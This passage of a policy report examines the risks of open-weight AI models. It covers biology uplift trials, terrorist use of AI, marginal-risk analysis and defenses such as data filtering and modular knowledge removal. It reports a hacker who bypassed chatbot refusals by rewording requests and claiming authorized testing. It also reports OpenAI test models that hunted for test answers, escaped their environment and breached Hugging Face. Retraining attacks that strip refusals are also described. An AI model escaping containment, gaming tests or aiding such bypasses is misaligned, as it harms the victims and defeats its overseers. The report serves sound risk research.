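Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean anything. The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without.

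Chat records and surveys help explain why those early gains didn't lead to more completed work. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to choose pieces of DNA, the models often made mistakes that a novice could not easily catch. People with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to do the steps by hand. Over the eight weeks, participants using models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

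So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore combined data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned, but it is still evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time.

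Forecasters had expected models to help novices much more than they did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). According to Hong and colleagues, the average forecast was that 27 percent of novices would complete the core tasks with models and 12 percent without. The forecasters also underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

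Even a modest gain per task could matter over a long project. Suppose an attacker must complete five stages, with an independent 40 percent chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is about 1 percent. If a model multiplies the chance at each stage by 1.4, the overall chance rises to about 5.5 percent. But this assumes that the model helps equally at every stage, including those it handles worst, and the laboratory trial showed no sign of gains building up across its three core tasks.

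Hong and colleagues point out that the trial is not a worst case. Newer models and specialized biology tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people are getting better at using them. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project, preferably without attracting attention.

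Neither trial set out to measure open models, but open models have since matched or passed the closed models of mid-2025 on many well-known tests. People can therefore probably now download a model at least as useful as those in the trials. It is harder to say how close open models are to today's closed ones in biology, because AISI's measurements concern hacking and it warns against applying them to other fields.

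### Training a model for harm to find its limits

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate how dangerous it could become by deliberately training it to be dangerous. Testing only the version that refuses harmful requests would reveal little, since an attacker can retrain it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, as Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

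OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions. The altered versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

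Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a graduate project at Tsinghua University, that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These were written questions, however, and the laboratory trial, which included o3, shows that a model with a near-expert score may give a beginner little help with laboratory work.

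This kind of test is more informative than asking a model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But it depends on the developer training the model as well as a determined attacker would, and people often find better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI's result is also out of date, because it compared gpt-oss with the models of summer 2025. The imaginary laboratory with a near-frontier model could not rely on that result and would have to run the test again, which might show a greater risk.

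Experts are a concern as well as novices. The same model might help a trained microbiologist more than a beginner, because the microbiologist can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. But a capable state program already has experts and may need the help less. Zhang's taxonomy is meant to make testers state which attacker they have in mind. It describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A group with a laboratory and several years to spend, for instance, could recover from many of the failures that stopped participants in an eight-week trial.

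Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic said even extensive testing could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. This reflects the limits of testing and does not mean Anthropic found that the model could provide such help.

### Would terrorists choose these tools?

A model can contribute to a terrorist catastrophe only if someone wants mass casualties and believes that AI is a good way to cause them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that most terrorist groups are cautious about technology, because a new kind of weapon that fails wastes scarce money and may lead the police to the group. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and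 effective.

When terrorists do adopt new technology, they usually use what is already on the market, as the Islamic State did with social media. CSIS therefore expects AI to matter most for propaganda, recruitment and support work such as planning, and to make inexperienced attackers modestly more competent. It cites a reported Indian charge sheet in which investigators allege that the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. CSIS also points out that most groups have limited interest in biological weapons and would face the same practical barriers seen in the laboratory trial.

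The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sketches two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions. In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, defined a major event by much the same thresholds that the FRONTIER Act uses for catastrophic risk. He expects the source of such an event to be either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

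That prediction is broad. The main case it excludes is an attack using a leading closed model with good safeguards, so an attack that confirmed the prediction would not necessarily show that openness was to blame. Scenarios can help developers and governments find weak points in advance, but an attack that is easy to imagine may still be very unlikely.

The most detailed evidence about an active group comes from northeast Nigeria, and it suggests that not all terrorists are slow to adopt AI. Antonia Juelich, another of the Belfer co-authors, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions used AI for tactical planning, help with weapons, security and reviewing missions afterward. According to ADF Magazine, which covers African security, the factions had specialized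 units and internal training for using AI.

Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional, though some of it was inventive. One former commander told Juelich about using AI to learn how to jump over trenches on motorcycles, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but some former members said the group had once considered weapons capable of mass casualties.

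These accounts depend on the memories of people who were last involved in 2024 and can't reliably say how much AI improved an attack. They are also little evidence about open weights. The tools included ChatGPT and Grok, which are mainly online services, and DeepSeek, which people may well have used through its chatbot instead of downloading the model.

A terrorist might not need an open model, because closed ones do not reliably refuse to help. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes covert tests in which common AI platforms produced viable attack plans. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) lists the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and says the plans included mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Someone with a viable plan can still fail through inexperience or nerves,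 or be stopped by the police. Open models would become more attractive, however, if the companies improved their safeguards or reported more of their users.

Conventional attacks can also count as catastrophic misuse. A large bombing can kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which meets Casper's definition, and it requires no new science. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. That advice fits the evidence on which weapons terrorists use. But a pandemic could kill far more people, so the risk of one can justify a large share of the testing even if it is much less likely.

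Biological terrorism is rare, but how reassuring that is depends on the reason. If few groups want biological weapons, better models will not change much, but if some have wanted them and failed, models could remove part of what stopped them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Aum was unusual, but a group's interest in such weapons can also change with what it thinks is feasible. A model that made the work look easier could tempt people who would otherwise have used guns.

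## How much danger does open release add?

Open release makes fake sexual images a bigger problem, because a company can block many such requests on a closed image generator but not on a private copy. It probably helps hackers and fraudsters too, but nobody has measured how much. The added danger is hard to measure partly because it depends on what an open model is compared with. Almost any single release looks minor next to the models people can already use, even while the total danger grows.

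### Marginal risk, step by step

A new model may add nothing to crime, however capable it is, if criminals could get the same help elsewhere. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) therefore argued that policy should depend on marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase a danger compared with closed models or older technology such as search engines. For most threats, it found the evidence "quite limited".

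*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much danger open release adds. The steps draw on threat modeling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The paper applies the steps to seven published studies. The table shows its assessment of Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a scammer tailors an email to a particular victim.

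| Step | Question for spear phishing | How well Hazell's study answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who sends the emails, and how? | Clearly: low-skilled criminals plan the scam and leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm does spear phishing do without open models? | Partly: it gives examples of successful scams but no wider estimate |
| Existing defenses | How well do email services and operating systems already stop it? | Hardly at all |
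| Evidence of marginal risk | Do open models help scammers get past those defenses? | Not at all |
| Ease of defense | Could defenders adapt? | Partly: it suggests AI-based defenses but not whether anyone needs them |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the conclusion? | Not at all: for instance, writing such emails may already have been cheap |

Hazell showed that a model can write convincing phishing emails, but not that more people would fall for scams as a result. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that they would. They argued that the text of a phishing email is usually harmless and that the danger comes from the attached malware, which spam filters, browsers and operating systems often stop. A closed model could write the same email.

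This argument is weaker for scams that need no malware. The fake invoice email that researchers got from WormGPT, for example, only had to persuade an employee to pay. NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might help cyberattackers most with phishing and similar manipulation. Both views can be right if open weights help only a little with every kind of attack, but neither group had figures on victims.

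Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies. Those six were insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make them wrong. The exception, a 2023 study of child sexual abuse images, found that realistic computer-generated images were still under 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums it examined, and that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion. These findings gave later researchers a baseline.

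In its own preliminary assessments, the group judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real adults. People had made such pictures in Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone without that skill make them.

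Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not show how to weigh an added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it can't assess a danger nobody has thought of yet.

### NTIA's advice and the evidence since

NTIA based its July 2024 report to the White House on marginal risk. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government to collect evidence, check it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to future models.

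NTIA added that a decision on any such restriction should compare the model with those whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall those weights. But it noted that distributing an unsafe model does not become wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. NTIA also saw a weakness in its own plan, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

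Governments have partly dealt with that problem. NTIA wanted officials to track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and Britain's AI Security Institute now measures that lag in hacking ability. The institute and its US counterpart also tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights.

The evidence on misuse has changed most for hacking. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. Attackers have since used DeepSeek's models to run much of an intrusion. These cases show that criminals use open models, but not that they would have failed without them. The ARTEX framework also runs on closed models, and no one has estimated how many of its victims would have escaped if open models did not exist.

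In 2023, critics complained that biology studies ignored what anyone could already find online. The two trials from February 2026 addressed this by including internet-only comparison groups, though neither was designed to compare open models with closed ones. For sexual images, later counts of downloadable models depicting real people support the original assessment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

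### How small increases add up

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. The main criticism since then has been that this approach can hide growth in total risk.

Suppose the risk of some crime starts at 100 and each of ten releases raises it by 10 percent. The first release brings the risk to 110, the second to 121, and the tenth to about 259, or 2.6 times the original level. Every developer could truthfully report an increase of 10 percent, even though the tenth release adds almost 24 points, more than twice as much as the first.

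*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two ways to measure the risk a new model adds. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, while a pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. If ten developers in turn each raise the risk by 10 percent, the tenth reports an increase of 10 percent against the post-AI baseline and 159 percent against the pre-AI one. The paper found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which overall risk rises without anyone detecting it.

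Real releases may not add up like this, because a criminal usually needs only one good model, and ten equally capable models may add little more danger than one. The calculation is more realistic when each release is stronger, cheaper or easier to run than the last, as leading open models have tended to be. Better defenses could also lower the total between releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that small increases can accumulate into a substantial one. Still, a developer who considers only the latest increase cannot know whether the total is 110 or 259.

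Closed developers make such comparisons too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. If a rival releases a similar model with weaker protections, a company might relax its own. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy formally allows the company to use this comparison to justify deploying a model. Open and closed developers could therefore each cite the other's releases to justify lower standards.

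*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor moral excuse for endangering everybody. It also argues that this excuse undermines cooperation, because developers should agree not to build models with unacceptable risks. This is a good argument against treating a low marginal risk as proof of safety, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to release a particular model, since withholding it protects few people if an equally capable one can be downloaded for free.

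The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should compare it with what people can already get. A government deciding how much danger to accept, or where to set a power threshold, needs a fixed baseline. Otherwise its limit will rise with every release. Developers could report how much danger a model adds relative to each baseline.

How dangerous an open release looks can depend heavily on what the model is compared with. On the biology test that Zhang describes, OpenAI's gpt-oss looked unremarkable next to other models, which suggests that publishing it added little danger. It might have looked far more worrying compared with what a beginner could do using a search engine.

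### Whether a closed model is a fair comparison

A closed model can also help criminals, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that its safeguards work. A fair comparison sets the open model against the closed model as a criminal would encounter it, with the filters on and some chance of losing the account.

Suppose a scammer can send 100 tailored emails a week by hand, 5,000 with a closed chatbot before the company closes the account, and 6,000 with an open model. The open model multiplies the scammer's output by 60 compared with writing by hand, but only by 1.2 compared with the closed chatbot. If the company gets better at spotting scams and closes the account after 500 emails, the same open model multiplies output by 12 compared with the closed chatbot. An open model's marginal risk can therefore grow after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

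Safeguards on closed models have sometimes done little to stop routine hacking. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research studied the hacker's files and found that the prompts were vague and showed little skill, and that Claude filled in the gaps. The hacker claimed to be doing an authorized test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one rule violation and Opus flagged nine, and the hacker got around all of them by rewording the requests. Uren thinks an open model such as Qwen 3.6 could now do the same work. If so, an open release gives this kind of attacker little extra help, at least until closed services get better at recognizing false claims of permission.

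Anthropic has published the largest set of cases involving a closed model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 accounts asked Claude to help develop malware. Only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a network, and these tended to be among the most dangerous.

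The company scored each account on who was behind it, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores measure how worrying an account was and do not show whether an attack succeeded.

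The study is strong evidence that criminals misuse closed models, but it cannot show what happens on open ones. It covers only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity the company could describe in enough detail. No one can make a matching list for models run on private machines. The people who use those models may also be different, perhaps more careful or better equipped. The study also does not follow users after a ban. Some may have given up, while others may have switched to an open model, and an estimate of marginal risk would need the number who switched. Anthropic also has an interest in showing what its monitoring catches, because its open competitors cannot offer the same service.

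Safeguards on closed models make more difference against other kinds of misuse. Bommasani and colleagues judged them relatively effective against sexual images. They also noted that a closed voice-cloning service can require a credit card and trace a recording to the customer who made it. They were unsure whether these measures would prevent scams, but the measures give a fraudster a reason to prefer an open model.

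### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

If an open model helps defenders more than attackers, its release could reduce the total danger. NVIDIA's open letter of 24 July 2026 makes this case. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use to detect and simulate attacks. It also says that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", because people can break into or misuse them, and because they concentrate risk in a few companies.

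Besides NVIDIA, the signatories with a commercial interest include Meta and Mistral, which have published open models; Hugging Face, which hosts them; and the security company CrowdStrike.

The signatories had a recent example to draw on: in early July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The agent then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack.

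The security team then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to the open GLM-5.2, running on its own machines. Using AI, it finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company.

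A few days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own closed models. It had been testing their hacking skills with some of their refusals reduced. While looking for the answers to the test, the models found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get out of the test environment, and then broke into Hugging Face.

Advocates of open models took the episode as vindication. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said they let the team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The independent developer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting security.

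The breach shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will examine malicious code, and that they may need to run it privately, but not that every such model has to be open to everyone. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Companies can give vetted defenders fuller access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the breach. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, favors this kind of tiered access, with real accountability. But a firm under attack may not have time to apply for access, and it may not want to send stolen passwords to an outside company.

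Hugging Face was also an unusual victim, with AI specialists on its staff and the hardware to run a large model. A small hospital would probably need outside help. GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders because it processed attack commands without refusing, which also makes it useful to criminals. The attacker who targeted South Korean banks two months later used its successor, GLM-5.3, for part of the work.

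Closed models carried out the attack, so it is a poor guide to how much open models help attackers. But it undermines the idea that keeping weights private is enough. Mishcon de Reya points out that a leading laboratory had lowered the safeguards itself, while the company under attack could not get past them.

Dario Amodei answered the letter within days, in a statement from Anthropic. He accepted that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, and denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban them. But he rejected the assumption that broad access must help defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. In biology, for example, he thought attackers might move much faster than defenders. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid vaccines. The first vaccines arrived in under a year, but producing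 and delivering enough of them took much longer.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models and can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small open developer can. Mishcon de Reya treats Amodei's support for exempting less capable models as a genuine attempt to answer this objection, but adds that AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of defense. In software, attackers and defenders need much the same skill, because a person who finds a flaw can either exploit it or fix it. Defenders can search their own code first and watch their own systems for signs of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues said their low estimate of the added danger from hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. In biology, knowing how to make a virus does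 not produce a vaccine. Victims of sexual images can only try to get the pictures removed.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for relying more on businesses that stand between a model and the harm, such as banks, social media platforms and companies that sell synthetic DNA. A DNA supplier that screens its orders could stop a biological attack whichever model the attacker had used. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post that argues there is a strong case against releasing sufficiently capable models, agrees that much better screening would reduce the danger, but objects that the necessary defenses do not exist yet.

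Closed models' lead over open ones gives software companies time to fix flaws, but it helps less in biology. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the lead at about six months and finds it more reassuring about AI escaping human control than about human misuse. Six months is too short to establish DNA screening worldwide or to make and deliver a new vaccine, so protection against a biological attack would have to be in place well before a dangerous model's weights become public.

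## What protection can be built into a model before release?

The best-tested way to protect an open model is to leave dangerous text out of its training data. In biology, this has withstood far more hostile retraining than defenses added later, though it can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. It is likely to help much less against hacking and fraud, which rely on skills that ordinary users want models to have.

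Users can remove a content filter, so any protection that has to survive release must be in the weights. Refusals are trained into the weights, but retraining easily reverses them, and the model still has the knowledge needed to answer dangerous questions. Researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out of the model or to make harmful retraining fail.

### Leaving out dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether leaving text about biological threats out of a model's training data would keep the model from learning about them. The team came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI.

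They first used a language model to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90 percent of the training documents passed this search and were kept. A second, slower program could then check whether the flagged documents were really about the unwanted subjects. A farming article that mentioned pathogens, for instance, might be harmless. Because so few documents needed the second check, it used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

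The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main stage of training, it removed every flagged document from the filtered models' data, about 8 percent of the total. For a shorter final stage, one version again left out every flagged document, while another used the second program to find and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share removed from about 9 percent to 5 percent.

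Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team tested the models with harmless questions meant to indirectly measure knowledge about biological weapons. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent. The team dropped the most guessable questions and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options, where the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no clear loss.

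The filtered models also resisted retraining on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier defenses had withstood. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

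Filtering failed when the missing information was supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the summary. With the summary, the filtered models answered well, much as an ordinary model did, because they lacked particular facts but could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the text.

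This weakness matters less if the user has to find the right paper first, since a person who has found it can read it without a model. But an AI agent can also do the searching. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full internet access. Nobody had tested this directly in large models when the paper came out.

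O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, because anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect finding good training material to be harder, since the harmless stand-in documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard the missing text is to find or write, which is why the team published its models and code but withheld the text it had removed.

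Protein models show that retraining can undo data filtering when the missing data is available. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers typically release the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. The resulting models were worse at viral proteins but about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost ability at modest cost.

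Finer filtering may work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data without its few unwanted passages. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it could still be trained to refuse medical requests despite having little medical knowledge.

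In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting such text correctly during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining as one trained with filtering alone.

These results are encouraging, but they come from small models and harmless stand-ins. Filtering can also fail in practice. *Open Technical Problems* notes that one version was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they checked, so it is hard to tell why filtering works in some models and not in others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists shared data filters and durable removal of dangerous knowledge as research goals.

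### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during the main training run, which is the expensive part. Defenses that a developer could add to a finished model would be much more convenient, and researchers have proposed dozens.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 defenses against harmful retraining and found two basic strategies. One tries to make the retraining ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing. The other lets the retraining remove the refusals but makes it wreck the model's general abilities, so that the model is useless to the attacker. In both cases the developer prepares for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short period of retraining, and cannot respond if the attacker does more.

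The team tested six of the defenses on four open models by continuing the same harmful training for longer. The defenses mostly just delayed the increase in harmfulness, and all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. However, one defense kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's other abilities.

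*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of attacks. It tested 21 open models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. For every model, at least one attack overcame its refusals while preserving most of its general ability.

According to *Open Technical Problems*, developers of defenses against tampering commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred steps. This gap is unsurprising because a defense usually works best against the attack its developers had in mind. Someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying different attacks and needs only one to work. A developer's own test is therefore weak evidence of tamper resistance unless outsiders have also tried to break the defense.

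### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from every user. A vaccine laboratory might need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public, and training a second leading model just for such customers would cost too much.

AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on a way around this, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it makes predictions with both its general weights and the virology module. Training on that text always adjusts the module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time, so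 most of what the model learns about virology collects in the module. During training on ordinary text, the developer sometimes switches on a random module, which teaches the model to work well whether or not the modules are there.

The developer can then delete the virology module and publish the rest. Vetted researchers could still use the full model through a service the developer controls.

The team first tried this on children's stories and was able to remove a chosen topic, such as aliens, from a small model. It then trained a model with 800 million parameters on ordinary text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model.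 One training run produced a set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one run can give 16 versions.

GRAM did better than filtering when the team labeled only half the training data. A filter misses unlabeled virology text, and the whole model then learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module learns much of that text anyway, apparently because it already specializes in similar material. On the removed subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training, while the GRAM model performed only as well as one that had completed 60 percent. This matters because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

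The evidence on tampering is thinner than it is for filtering. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens of the removed material, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether someone could use them to do harm. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models still performed better on those subjects than smaller ones did. The team has not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

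Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open models mentioned this research as a possible way to make them safer. But *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never use it. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

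Most people who use a language model never ask about the genetics of dangerous viruses, so filtering the subject out of the training data affects few users. A filter can find much of this material because it has its own vocabulary and makes up a small share of the data. Some people lose out, including vaccine researchers, who would need another model or a version with the knowledge left in.

Hacking skills are harder to separate from legitimate ones, because people who look for flaws in programs and people who write or repair them both need to understand how programs work. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding skills are highly valuable for legitimate work but can also be used in offensive cyber operations. A developer could leave collections of attack code out of the training data, but a model that is good at programming might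 work out many of the same techniques. Removing more would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face's security team, which needed a model that could make sense of attack commands.

The team trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on research papers about security and left ordinary programming in the general part of the model. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but nobody tested whether it became worse at breaking into computers.

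Developers can remove even less training data to prevent fraud, since a scam message uses the same language as a real one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. In some studies, filtering out toxic text made models easier to manipulate. The imaginary university group could therefore do little in training to keep its small model from writing scam messages without making it worse at writing in general.

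Image models looked more promising, since few legitimate users need one that can produce sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two generations of Stable Diffusion. The developer trained the first on poorly filtered images from the web, including sexual ones, and it became a common tool for making fake nudes. The developer filtered out much of the sexual content before training the second, and people used it far less for this purpose. That suggests filtering discourages misuse, but people who wanted such images could still use the first version.

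Kamachee and colleagues found the same pattern in video, where a few open model families account for most of the sexual AI content on the sites they studied. Better choices by a handful of developers could therefore significantly reduce this content, even if determined users found a way around them.

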